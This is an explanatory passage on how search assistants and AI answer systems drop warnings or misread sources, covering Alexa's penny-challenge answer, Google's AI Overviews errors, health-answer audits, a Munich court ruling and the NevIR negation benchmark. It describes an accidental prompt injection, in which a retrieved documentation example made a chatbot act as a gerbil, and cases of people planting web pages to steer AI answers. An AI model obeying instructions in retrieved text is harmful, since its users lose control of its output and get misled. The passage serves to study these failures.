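Journalists who tried Alexa afterwards found that the answer was gone, but their tests didn't show whether Amazon had blocked that one answer or changed how Alexa extracts answers from pages. When 9to5Mac made similar requests, Alexa suggested a Fortnite game or defined the word "challenge". PhoneArena asked about the penny challenge by name and at first got "I don't know that one". Alexa later described it as a way to save money, an answer that a member of the public had submitted through Amazon's crowdsourcing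 service after the story broke.

PhoneArena also asked Alexa whether to do the penny challenge, and Alexa said it didn't know. A child who had heard about the dare at school could have asked the same question and received no warning, although the original article contained a clear one.

The published checks didn't test whether Amazon had improved the extraction itself. That would have required asking Alexa about other dares from pages where the warning follows the description.

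### Mentioning an instruction and giving one

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that someone who says bananas have a peel is using the word, while someone who says "bananas" has seven letters is mentioning it. People can mention instructions too. The penny article described the steps of the dare to show parents what children were doing, and Alexa gave those steps to the girl as something to do.

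Quotation marks often signal a mention, but the penny sentence had none, and informal writing online frequently omits them. Gligorić and colleagues tested how well language models distinguish mention from use. In each pair of test statements, one person made a hateful or false claim and another repeated some of its words to reject it. GPT-4 mistook the rejection for a real use of the claim in 20 percent of the hate-speech cases and 23 percent of the misinformation cases. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so those rates are weak evidence about current models.

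The risk in that study was that a moderation system would delete a reply correcting a false claim. A safety filter for search answers could make a similar mistake by removing pages that describe a dangerous dare in order to warn people about it.

A system can also obey an instruction that its source only mentions. *Accidental prompt injection against RAG applications* (Willison, 2024) describes a demonstration chatbot that another developer built from the documentation for Willison's software. Someone asked it "what is the meaning of life?" It replied "As a witty gerbil" and compared life to finding the perfect combination of snacks.

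Willison traced the gerbil to the software's release notes, which introduced an option for continuing an earlier conversation. The example began with the prompt "Pretend to be a witty gerbil, say hi briefly", followed by the gerbil's reply and a question about snacks. The documentation didn't cover the meaning of life, so a keyword search might have found nothing. But a search based on embeddings ranks passages by similarity and always returns the closest, even when the match is poor. The chatbot's software then put the example into the same prompt as the user's question, and the language model began acting as a gerbil.

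Willison calls this an accidental prompt injection, meaning that text in a retrieved document changed the model's behaviour though nobody intended it to. The model may have been imitating the example as much as obeying it, since the gerbil's original replies also included "dear human" and a love of snacks.

Alexa repeated a sentence without the warning around it. The release notes, by contrast, put the gerbil prompt in quotation marks and explained what the example was for. If the chatbot retrieved the whole section, the model had this context and still treated the example as part of its own conversation, so keeping the surrounding text is not always enough to prevent the error.

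One proposed remedy is to mark retrieved text inside the model. Ordinary language models represent a word with the same list of numbers whether it comes from an instruction or a document. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a design that rotates the lists for document text, so that the model can distinguish the two from its first layer. This might have stopped the chatbot from following the instruction to act as a gerbil. It wouldn't have helped with the penny challenge, because Alexa did not follow the instruction itself. It used the article as material for an answer and passed the instruction on to someone who could follow it.

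## Jokes and debunked claims in Google's AI Overviews, 2024

Google launched AI Overviews for everyone in the United States in May 2024. Within days, people were sharing answers that recommended glue on pizza, advised eating a rock a day and called Barack Obama a Muslim president. Google has since changed the feature and its model, so these answers are poor evidence of how often Overviews are wrong now. But they show that a system can misrepresent a source without dropping a warning. The seizure snippet and the penny challenge answer left out the words "do not" from their source pages, while the glue and rock answers presented jokes as serious advice.

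### Where the three answers came from

The glue answer appeared when someone searched for "cheese not sticking to pizza". The Overview suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to make the sauce tackier. Digital Trends (2024) traced this to an 11-year-old comment on the discussion site Reddit. The commenter had recommended an eighth of a cup of Elmer's glue, according to Foodie's *PSA — Please Don't Use Glue To Make Cheese Stick To Pizza*, and readers' upvotes had put the comment at the top of its thread. People upvote jokes because they're funny, but a program could easily treat the votes as a sign of good advice. Google had paid for access to this material under a licensing deal worth $60 million a year, according to 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith*, whose title names the commenter.

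The rock answer began with a story in The Onion, an American satirical newspaper, in which Berkeley geologists recommended eating at least one small rock a day, hidden in peanut butter or ice cream if necessary. When people asked "How many rocks should I eat?", Google cited a copy on the website of ResFrac, a company that makes geological software. ResFrac reposted the story in 2021 as *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* because The Onion had illustrated it with a photograph of one of the company's advisers. In May 2024 ResFrac added a note welcoming its "AI visitors" and confirming that Google had listed it as a source.

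Readers know not to believe The Onion's stories mainly because of its name. That signal had weakened before Google's system read the page, because the story was on a geology company's website, where people might reasonably look for geologists' views. One Foot Tsunami's *Warning* (2024) notes that Google's ordinary results apparently showed the same text but listed the source more clearly.

When Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, asked Google how many Muslims had been US president, its AI Overview answered, "The United States has had one Muslim president, Barack Hussein Obama" (Associated Press, 2024). Obama is a Christian. The Overview cited "Barack Hussein Obama: America's First Muslim President?", a chapter by Rebecca Anne Goetz in a 2016 book from Oxford University Press. Mitchell said the chapter referred to the false theory without supporting it.

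deHahn (2024), in *Google takes down incorrect AI answer*, got the same answer and found that it also cited a Wikipedia page on presidents' religions, which mentions the conspiracy theory. When deHahn entered the same question without its question mark, the Overview correctly said that the country had never had a Muslim president. So the system could find the right answer, and a trivial change in the query decided whether it did.

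Domus' *How’s Google’s AI-powered search, Overviews, performing?* (2024) quotes MIT Technology Review's judgment that the system took the chapter to mean the exact opposite of what its author intended. It isn't clear how much of the chapter the model received. Misreading the whole chapter would be a serious failure, but if the model had only the title, the question mark was the only sign of doubt.

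### Real answers and faked screenshots

Many other screenshots from that month were fake. In its blog post *AI Overviews* of 30 May 2024, Google said that people had invented answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression, and that "Those AI Overviews never appeared". Quartz reported this denial in an article that also presented as real a viral answer telling a depressed user to jump off the Golden Gate Bridge.

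Google had an interest in denying the worst examples, and outsiders can't easily check, because answers vary from one search to the next and Google removes bad ones. A screenshot alone therefore proves little. The evidence for the other three answers is much better:

| Answer | Source | What told readers not to believe it | Evidence that the answer was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put glue in pizza sauce | A Reddit comment | The absurd advice and the joking tone of the forum | Google acknowledged it |
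| Eat a rock a day | An Onion story on ResFrac's website | The Onion's reputation and the story's absurd details | Google acknowledged it, and ResFrac confirmed the citation |
| Obama was a Muslim president | A scholarly chapter | The author's purpose and the question mark in the title | A reporter reproduced it, and Google took it down |

### Why restoring a sentence wouldn't help

Google could have fixed the seizure snippet by adding one heading. But the glue comment would read as a recommendation even if a system quoted it in full, because the joke depends on readers knowing that nobody puts glue in food.

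The warning in the rock story is part of the joke. In the last sentence, geologists issue it after "overzealous Americans" go to hospital for trying to eat boulders. A program that looked for warnings would find this one and might treat smaller rocks as safe to eat.

In 2022 The Needling, a satirical site in Seattle, published a headline in which geologists promised readers that Mount Rainier wouldn't erupt while they were alive, "with Possible Exception of Very End". GeekWire reported that the story later appeared in AI Overviews for searches about the volcano. Without the last six words, readers could take the headline as reassurance about a real danger.

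The Obama chapter is closer to a fact check. Its title contains Obama's name and the key words of the false claim, so it closely matches a search for Muslim presidents. Google had made a similar mistake years earlier, even though the correction in the source was more obvious. Oxford University Press' *What religion is Barack Obama?* (2016) describes an answer box that displayed the word "Muslim" in large type above a line from Wikipedia that began "Though Obama is a practicing Christian".

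A careful citation check would reject the Obama answer, because the cited chapter doesn't claim that he is a Muslim, but it would accept the glue answer, because the cited comment does recommend glue. To reject the glue answer, a system has to judge whether the commenter was serious, which is one aim of stance classification.

In 2017 a neuroscience writer known as Neuroskeptic invented "Kyloren syndrome", named after a *Star Wars* character, for a parody paper meant to expose poor standards in scientific publishing. In 2024 an AI Overview described the syndrome as real and explained how mothers pass it to their children. It cited the parody itself, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overview confidently presents fake 'Kyloren syndrome' as real medical condition*. ChatGPT's search feature traced the name to a parody article. This one example shows that software could find the missing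 context at the time, though not that ChatGPT was generally better at recognising jokes.

### When the joke is the closest match

Google attributed the rock answer to a "data void", a topic on which the web has little good information. Practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and hardly any serious author had written about it. A page about swallowed stones might contain useful medical facts, but it wouldn't give a daily number to eat. The Onion's story gave one, so it matched the question better than any serious page.

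A joke about a well-covered topic has to outrank many serious pages, and even if it's retrieved, the model will probably also receive passages that contradict it. But when a topic has almost no coverage, the joke may be all the model receives, and Google's 2022 check, which compared short answers with other high-quality pages, would have had little to compare it with. Copies make this worse, because a program could count The Onion's story and ResFrac's copy as two sources that agree.

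Gaps in the web's coverage explain the rocks answer well, but not the other two. Cheese sliding off pizza is a common cooking problem, and Foodie lists ordinary remedies, such as changing the thickness of the sauce or cutting the toppings smaller. The words "You can also" suggest that the Overview gave some sensible advice before recommending glue. Presidents' religions are also well documented. Google had plenty of good pages for both questions and still used a bad match, so filling the gaps wouldn't have been enough. Indicator, a publication about online deception, pointed out that featured snippets had shown the same weakness seven years earlier.

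People have since used data voids deliberately. In 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his website, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", with results from a made-up contest in South Dakota. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini repeated his claim to be a champion. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that the topic had almost no search interest, so one page could easily dominate. Germain said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had heard people were doing this across the internet.

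*Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports a much more harmful case described by the FBI. An Oregon man allegedly posed as a professional American football player, with AI Overviews supporting his story, and he and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. Unlike The Onion, people who plant false pages want readers to believe them, so a satire detector wouldn't help. But a planted page, like a joke, is more likely to be used in an answer when there are few other sources.

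### Google's explanation and its restrictions

Google said in a post of 30 May that AI Overviews generally don't "hallucinate", because they show only information backed by top web results. It said that when they go wrong, the usual reasons are a misread question, a misread "nuance of language on the web" or a lack of good information. These reasons fairly describe the three answers. But linking to sources did not prevent the errors, and Google said that the rock Overview "faithfully linked" to one of the only websites that tackled the question.

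The company announced more than a dozen technical changes, including these:

- better detection of nonsensical questions, which shouldn't get an Overview
- limits on satire and humour as sources
- limits on posts by users where an answer could give misleading advice
- fewer Overviews for the kinds of question where they had been unhelpful
- further restrictions on health questions

Google also said that Overviews broke its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. That figure covers harmful, obscene and otherwise prohibited answers, so it doesn't measure how often Overviews were wrong. On accuracy, Google said only that, in its tests, Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets.

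Most of these changes control which questions get an Overview and which pages it can use. They can remove many bad answers quickly, even if the model understands jokes no better. Google also seems to have shown Overviews much less often. *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) cites an estimate from the marketing company BrightEdge that the share of searches with Overviews fell from 84 to 15 percent. Google disputed this, saying BrightEdge had studied an unrepresentative set of queries. Android Authority reported a smaller drop, from 27 to 11 percent.

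### The errors that came back

The glue answer returned within weeks. In June 2024 Colin McMillen, a former Google employee, searched for "how much glue to add to pizza" and was told to use an eighth of a cup. This time the sources were news articles about Google's mistake. 9to5Google reported that The Verge got the same result and also found a featured snippet with the information. When 9to5Google tried the query, it could no longer get an Overview.

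A limit on user posts couldn't have prevented this, because journalists at established publications had written the new sources. Like the Obama chapter, their articles repeated a false claim to discuss it. The answer was still wrong even though press coverage had filled the data void. Good coverage helps only if the system can distinguish reports about bad advice from the advice itself.

The new limits also failed to block some satire. In February 2025 an Overview included the claim that microscopic bees power computers. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a scholarly commentary, includes this example. Alex Reviews Tech, an Australian technology site, got the answer by searching for "bees in my computer" and traced it to a 2021 April Fools' post. Very few people would search for that, and the results seemed to vary between countries.

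Two months later Ben Black, who runs a community news site in the Welsh town of Cwmbran, found one of his jokes in an Overview. In 2020 he had written that Guinness World Records recognised the town for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. The BBC's *'Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news'* reports that he labelled the story as a prank the same afternoon, but a national news site copied it without permission. The Overview said Cwmbran "reportedly" had the world's highest concentration of roundabouts. The word hints that the claim came from a source, but implies that the source was a news report rather than a joke.

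A list of satirical publications would include The Onion but not Black's site, which publishes real news the rest of the year. Black was right to add the label, but it may have made no difference if Google's system used a copy without it.

Google's detection of nonsensical questions also had gaps. In April 2025 people made up sayings and found that Overviews would explain them. Straight Arrow News' *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* describes a search for the meaning of "milk the thunder", which produced an explanation citing an article that never mentions the phrase. This was hallucination, since no source contained the wrong meaning, but Google had said that nonsensical questions like this shouldn't get an Overview.

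The wording of a question could still influence AI Overviews in January 2026. Researchers at the ADM+S Centre in Australia studied Overviews about the aircraft-trail and "15-minute cities" conspiracy theories and found that some reinforced ideas suggested by the search terms. Even after Google introduced its health restrictions, The Guardian found health answers that left out conditions patients needed to know.

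Accuracy has improved overall. According to Liberty Nation, the AI company Oumi checked 4,326 Google results and found 85 percent accurate with Gemini 2 and 91 percent with Gemini 3. Popular Science's *Study* reports that Reddit posts are still among the sources. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) describes another analysis, which found that one in nine claims in Overviews had no support in the cited sources. Neither figure measures how often Overviews still present jokes as advice. The second analysis would count an answer that accurately repeated the glue comment as supported.

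## Missing conditions in Google's AI health answers, 2025 and 2026

Most people could see that putting glue on pizza was wrong, but a patient can't easily tell that a sensible-looking normal range for a liver test applies to someone of a different age or sex.

In January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation of health answers in Google's AI Overviews. The newspaper ran medical searches and showed the answers to charities, medical experts and patient information groups. Several of them called the answers misleading or wrong, according to Search Engine Journal. Google disputed the findings.

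### Which answers had lost a condition

| Search topic | What the Overview did | Experts' objection | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal range for liver blood tests | Listed numbers without allowing for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality | Seriously ill people could think their results were normal | Missing qualifier |
| Diet with pancreatic cancer | Told patients to avoid high-fat foods | "Completely incorrect" and possibly dangerous | Wrong advice |
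| Tests for vaginal cancer | Included the pap test | "Completely wrong information" | Wrong fact |
| Psychosis and eating disorders | Gave what the charity Mind called "very dangerous advice" | Could lead people to avoid seeking help | Unclear |

The liver answers are the clearest example of a missing qualifier, because they gave numbers that were true only for some patients without saying so. In The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*, Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust points out that the Overviews also didn't warn that people with serious liver disease can get normal results and still need medical care.

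The advice on pancreatic cancer was wrong for the patients it addressed. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK said that following it could jeopardise a person's chances of being well enough for treatment. People with this cancer often lose weight and need the calories. The advice may have lost a condition, since doctors recommend low-fat diets for some other illnesses of the pancreas, but that is a guess. The pap test answer was also a plain error, since the test looks for abnormal cells in the cervix.

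The mental health answers are harder to classify. Stephen Buckley, Mind's head of information, called some of them incorrect and said others could put people off seeking help. An answer could discourage people by giving bad advice or by leaving out a sentence about when to get help.

### Google's replies

Google first said that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that, as far as it could tell, the answers linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. It also said that the "vast majority" of Overviews were factual and helpful, and repeated its 2024 claim that they were about as accurate as featured snippets.

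A screenshot that cuts off the end of an AI Overview may leave out a condition and make the answer look worse than it was. But Google itself shortens long Overviews, so a user who doesn't open the rest also sees an incomplete answer.

Google later told The Independent that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. That may well be true of the liver ranges, but the charities objected to what the Overviews left out. Google came closer to addressing that objection when it added that it works on broad improvements where Overviews "miss some context".

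### How correct numbers can mislead

A laboratory usually sets the normal range for a test by measuring healthy people and taking the middle 95 percent of their results. The range therefore depends on the people measured and the laboratory's equipment.

Suppose the upper limit for a liver enzyme is 50 in men and 35 in women (these figures are invented). An answer gives the normal range as "up to 50", and a woman whose result is 45 concludes that she is fine. 50 is the correct limit for men, and a medical page that gives it for men would appear to support the answer, but the answer misleads her because it omits that condition.

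Even the right range can give false reassurance. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 patients take the test and 100 of them have serious liver disease. Of those 100, 30 get normal results. Of the 900 without the disease, 95 percent get normal results, which is 855 people. A patient with a normal result then has this chance of having the disease:

30 ÷ (30 + 855) = 3.4 percent.

That chance is much lower than the 10 percent before the test, but a doctor who knew about the patient's symptoms wouldn't dismiss it. A patient who had read only the range might cancel the follow-up appointment.

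The layout can make this worse. Hebditch said that a liver function test is a collection of different blood tests, and that the Overviews listed them in bold. Readers could easily miss that the numbers might not be right for their own test.

So Google's clinicians could find every number accurate while the British Liver Trust was right to call the answer potentially harmful.

### What Google removed

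Google stopped showing Overviews for two of the searches, about normal results for liver blood tests and for liver function tests. It wouldn't comment on individual removals. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) notes that the change covered only the phrases the Guardian had flagged. Searches for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", which use the abbreviation for liver function test, still produced Overviews. Google said it was reviewing those too.

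The Overviews seem to have disappeared quickly. Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* describes checks made several hours after the Guardian's report, when none of the reworded searches produced an Overview. Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode.

Removing answers phrase by phrase protects people who use those phrases, but someone who asks about a different blood test may still get an answer that omits the same kind of condition. As with Amazon's fix for the penny challenge, removing an answer doesn't show that the system has become better at keeping conditions in its answers.

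Gizmodo's *Google pulls some health-related AI Overviews* reports that users saw short extracts from ordinary search results in place of the Overviews. These extracts aren't necessarily safer, because medical pages often put the note about age, sex and laboratory differences below the numbers, and an extract that stops at the last number would also omit it.

### The disclaimer behind "Show more"

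Google had said that AI Overviews "will inform people when it's important to seek out expert advice". But in February 2026, Gregory reported in the Guardian article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that Google showed no disclaimer when users first saw medical advice. The disclaimer appeared only after they clicked "Show more" to open the rest of the answer.

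Pat Pataranutaporn, who researches human-computer interaction at MIT, said that disclaimers interrupt people's automatic trust in an answer. This interruption is needed partly because users may misjudge their symptoms or leave out important facts when they ask a question.

Hiding a disclaimer is a different problem from dropping a source's warning. Google writes the disclaimer in general wording that can go under any health answer, while a source's warning is about a particular danger. A prominent "see a doctor" above the liver ranges might have persuaded some patients to keep their appointments, but it wouldn't have shown a woman that she was looking at the range for men. An Overview could also include every condition from its sources and still hide Google's disclaimer.

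Schwartz (2026), in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries*, reported in August that some Overviews now open fully by themselves. If Google still puts the disclaimer at the end, users can reach it in those Overviews by scrolling.

### Checking 98,020 claims against their sources

The Guardian's examples show that these errors happen, but not how often. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI guidance hurts someone, no record exists outside the platform and independent researchers can't measure the consequences. Researchers can still check the answers for errors.

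*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) is the largest recent study of these answers. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, it ran 55,393 searches taken from Google's lists of trending topics in the United States and collected 7,583 Overviews. Searches phrased as questions produced an Overview 64.7 percent of the time, compared with 9.5 percent for other searches.

A language model then split each Overview into separate factual claims. In a second step, the model compared every claim with the text of the pages that the Overview cited and gave it one of five labels:

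| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | A cited page supports it in less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% |

The last three labels add up to 11.0 percent. Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. The true rate could still be lower, because the software didn't read social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent.

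Health had the highest share of supported claims among the 19 topics, at 94.8 percent. This is encouraging but based on only 74 Overviews. Trending searches are also mostly about sport and entertainment, and someone with a blood test result is likely to ask a question that isn't trending.

The study can't show how often Overviews lose warnings, because its "omitted" label applies when the source lacks something in the answer, not when the answer lacks a warning in the source. None of the labels covers a claim broader than its source. If a page gives 50 as the limit for men and the Overview gives it as the limit for everyone, the model could reasonably mark the claim as clear. Its instructions included checking that each number belonged to the right person or thing. That check should catch an answer that gives the men's limit for women, but it may not catch one that doesn't mention sex.

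The study also left out most of the text that could turn into a harmful instruction, because the model that split up the Overviews was instructed to omit "advice, instructions, recommendations to the reader". "Avoid high-fat foods" and the seizure snippet's "hold the person down" would probably never have reached the checking step. The high score for health therefore applies to factual statements, not advice.

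The software also clicked "Show more" before it saved each Overview, so it checked longer answers than many users read.

Google had defended the answers in the Guardian's investigation partly by pointing to the quality of their sources. Xu and colleagues found that the cited sites were, on average, more credible than the full first page of results, though slightly less credible than the top three. They also found that the quality of the sources had little to do with how faithfully the Overviews reported them. An answer that takes a liver test range from a hospital's page can still mislead if it omits the hospital's conditions.

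The Guardian had also noticed that repeating a search could produce a different answer. Xu and colleagues compared 17,867 pairs of identical searches from different days. When both searches produced an Overview, the wording was exactly the same in only 0.06 percent of pairs. On average, about 16 percent of the pages cited in either answer were cited in both. Answers to trending searches may vary more than answers about blood tests because news changes quickly. Still, one good answer doesn't show that the next patient who runs the same search will also get a good one.

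### Comparing Overviews with featured snippets

An earlier audit, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, comes closer to measuring missing conditions. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) asked Google 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy on 8 and 9 April 2025. They took 1,037 from a public collection of real Bing searches and wrote the other 471 as neutral, positive and negative versions of 157 yes-or-no questions, such as whether juice is "safe" or "unsafe" for infants.

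Google showed an Overview for 84 percent of the questions and a featured snippet for 32.5 percent. Both appeared for 322 questions, so the researchers could compare the two answers. They judged the answers themselves instead of using a language model.

In 32.3 percent of the pairs, the Overview and the snippet were inconsistent. Most of the conflicts were about numbers, such as how long baby acne lasts, and many of those are fairly harmless. Direct opposites made up 1.8 percent of all pairs. Another 11.8 percent had other mismatches, including different conditions for the same advice. These examples show conditions that were in only one of the two answers:

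| Question | AI Overview | Featured snippet |
|---|---|---|
| Can pregnant women eat ice cream? | Yes, if it is pasteurised and contains no raw egg | Enjoy it like other sugary treats |
| Can a baby sleep with a pacifier? | Yes, it is generally safe | Breastfed babies should wait until they are at least three to four weeks old and feeding well |
| Can a pregnant woman take Alka-Seltzer? | Generally avoid it, because it contains aspirin | Avoid it unless your provider prescribes it |

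The Overview includes the important condition in its answer about ice cream, and the snippet includes it in its answer about pacifiers. The two formats may be about equally accurate, as Google claims, but that wouldn't make either dependable.

A missing condition might also explain one of the direct contradictions. When asked whether feta is unsafe during pregnancy, Google answered in an Overview that it can be, but the snippet below listed feta among safe dairy foods. Hu and colleagues note that the danger comes from feta made with unpasteurised milk, which may contain *Listeria*, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage. Both answers could be correct if the snippet referred to pasteurised feta, and including the word "pasteurised" would have removed the contradiction.

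Google also highlights part of many answers, and people in a hurry may read only that part. When the researchers compared just the highlighted text, the share of inconsistent pairs rose to 40.7 percent. In an answer about brie, the full text said that pregnant women "should avoid" soft cheeses with a white coating. The highlight began after those two words and covered only the description of the cheeses. This is a milder form of the seizure snippet's error, because the warning was still on the screen, immediately before the highlight.

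Only 11 percent of Overviews and 7 percent of snippets suggested consulting a health professional. Hu and colleagues call such suggestions safeguards but acknowledge that nobody has established which questions need one. The low figures are a reason for concern about whether Google's answers are cautious enough in general, but they don't measure how often warnings are dropped. An answer about ice cream could recommend asking a doctor and still omit the warning about raw eggs.

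A more serious limit is that the researchers compared the paired answers with each other, not with the pages they came from. A mismatch can show that one answer lacks a condition, but not whether its source included it. If both answers drop the same condition, the pair counts as consistent, so answers in the remaining two-thirds of pairs may still be incomplete.

The audit found some signs that Google's controls were working. The code of the results pages contained another 157 Overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users. Only 31 percent of the hidden answers agreed with the featured snippet, compared with 67 percent of the visible ones, so Google seems to have been holding back some of its worse answers. The audit also found no clear evidence that Overviews became more positive or negative to match the question, unlike the snippets about reptiles as pets that Google described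 in 2018.

To measure lost warnings directly, an audit would have to start from source pages with known conditions and count how many of those conditions appear in the answer. Birkun and Gautam did this for first-aid snippets, but with only 27 answers. Other researchers have done it in controlled studies of summaries of medical documents.

### The Munich ruling on false answers

The Munich Regional Court I considered who is responsible when an AI Overview is wrong, and on 28 May 2026 it granted a publishing house and its subsidiary a temporary injunction against Google.

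The case began with searches that included the word "scam". The Overviews described the two companies as "known for dubious business practices", according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. Google's system had confused the companies with other businesses (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

According to an English translation of the judgment, Munich Regional Court I (2026), Google said it couldn't process the companies' first complaint and referred them to an online form. After they filled it in, Google asked for more information. Meanwhile, some searches began to produce a new Overview that warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. As with the Obama answer in 2024, the system could produce a correct version, but not reliably.

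German law usually treats a search engine as only indirectly responsible for the pages it lists, so it becomes liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* explains why the Munich court instead held Google directly liable for its Overviews. An Overview rearranges its sources into a new text, and the ones in this case made claims that appeared in none of the cited pages. Courts had also given search engines special protection because people couldn't use the internet without them, but the Munich court found that people can manage without Overviews because the ordinary links already help them navigate the internet.

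PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports a further reason, that the victims might otherwise have had no legal remedy. If a false claim appears on no website, the victim has no website owner to sue.

Google argued that users can check the sources, and its help page advises them to check important information in more than one place. The court rejected Google's argument, partly because an Overview reads like a complete answer and has no visible warning that it may be unreliable. The placement of disclaimers could therefore affect court rulings as well as patients.

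The ruling may not last. Google is set to appeal, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice is expected to consider a related question in a case from Hamm.

The injunction also doesn't cover omissions. The official German text, LG München I (2026), lists the statements that Google may not repeat, for example that the subsidiary lures customers into subscription traps or ignores written enquiries. All of them are false claims about a named company. A liver test range that leaves out the patient's sex isn't a claim about any company, and its numbers may be correct. The numbers probably also appear on a cited page, so the argument about claims found in no source wouldn't apply.

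The court's reasoning could still help someone who brings a case about a missing condition. If an Overview is Google's own text, Google is responsible for what the text leaves out as well as what it includes. A court would have to decide whether the omission made the answer false, a question the Munich judges didn't need to settle.

The court's reasoning is less helpful for copied answers. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the court distinguished newly generated text from search results that quote their sources directly. It wasn't ruling on featured snippets, but a snippet is a direct quotation, so the seizure list would seem to be more protected than generated text, even though its meaning was reversed.

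## Missing the word "not" in search and question answering

The incidents so far show what users received, but usually not which part of the system lost the warning. Researchers can test the parts separately. Negation suits such tests because adding or removing one word can reverse a text's meaning while its subject, length and vocabulary stay almost the same. A system can miss a "not" when searching for text, when reading it, or both.

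### How NevIR tests a search system

*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023), whose first figure is a screenshot of the seizure snippet, tests whether search systems account for negation. It uses 2,556 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs that differ mainly by a negation. In one pair, both paragraphs describe cheaper steel alloys replacing nickel in coins in the late twentieth century, but one adds "except in the United States and Canada" and the other "throughout the United States, Canada, and elsewhere in the Americas".

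For each paragraph, paid workers then wrote one query that the other paragraph couldn't answer. For the coins, the queries were "What countries did not replace nickel with iron alloys in the 20th century?" and the same question without the "not". Workers couldn't use any word that appeared in only one of the two paragraphs, so a system can't pass by matching words. People find the task easy. Three people each ranked ten pairs and made no mistakes.

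A system gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right paragraph first for both queries. A system that guesses has a one-in-two chance on each query, so its expected score is

½ × ½ = ¼, or 25 percent.

A system that ignores negation does worse than one that guesses. With invented scores for the coin paragraphs, it might produce this:

| Query | Score of "except" paragraph | Score of "throughout" paragraph | Ranked first | Correct? |
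|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which countries did not replace nickel? | 0.81 | 0.80 | "Except" | Yes |
| Which countries replaced nickel? | 0.84 | 0.82 | "Except" | No |

Without the "not", the two queries are nearly identical, so the system ranks the same paragraph first for both. That paragraph is correct for only one of them, so the system gets half of the single queries right and scores zero on every pair.

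The same thing follows from the arithmetic of embeddings. Call the embeddings of the two queries *q*₁ and *q*₂, and those of the paragraphs *d*₁ and *d*₂. The system multiplies a query's embedding with a paragraph's to get a score, so it ranks both queries correctly only if

*q*₁ · (*d*₁ − *d*₂) > 0 and *q*₂ · (*d*₁ − *d*₂) < 0.

If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are almost the same list of numbers, the two products will nearly always have the same sign, so one of the conditions fails. Weller and colleagues found that the embeddings of the two paragraphs in a pair were also nearly identical.

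### Why some designs notice more than others

The results depended heavily on when a system lets the words of the query meet the words of the document.

| Design | When the words meet | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching (sparse) | Only where the two texts share weighted words | 2.0–8.7% |
| One embedding per text | Never, since the system compares two finished embeddings | 6.8–11.1% |
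| Late interaction | After the model has turned each word into its own embedding | 13.0–19.7% |
| Cross-encoder | From the start, because one model reads both texts together | 22.4–50.6% |
| Guessing | | 25% |

Word-matching systems add up weights for the words two texts share. The simplest one scored only 2 percent, partly because workers couldn't use distinctive words. SPLADE, which uses a neural network to set the weights, did a little better.

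A single-embedding model compresses a paragraph into one list of numbers before anyone asks a question. The coin paragraph's list has to work for questions about corrosion, silver or steel as well as Canada, so an exception at the end of a sentence probably has little effect on it.

A late-interaction model, such as ColBERT, keeps one embedding for each word or part of a word. For each query word *i* it finds the most similar document word *j*, and then it adds up those best matches:

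score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (*q*ᵢ · *d*ⱼ).

A "not" in the document contributes to this sum directly only if it is the best match for some word in the query. In the examples that Weller and colleagues inspected, the first version of ColBERT never matched a query word to the negation. The formula allows such matches, and the model learned to make them after training on NevIR.

A cross-encoder, the usual kind of reranker, can compare "did not replace" with "except" while processing the meaning of each. The largest one tested, a version of MonoT5 with nearly 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), got 50.6 percent of pairs right, and the smallest version got 27.7 percent.

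A model's design doesn't fully explain its score, since two cross-encoders scored slightly below chance. Cross-encoders trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another generally did better than those trained on web searches, probably because their training material contained more negation. A system with a low score may not have understood even the few pairs it got right. RocketQA, a single-embedding model, ranked both queries the wrong way round in about 20 percent of pairs, more than twice the share it got right.

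### What newer models gained and what they cost

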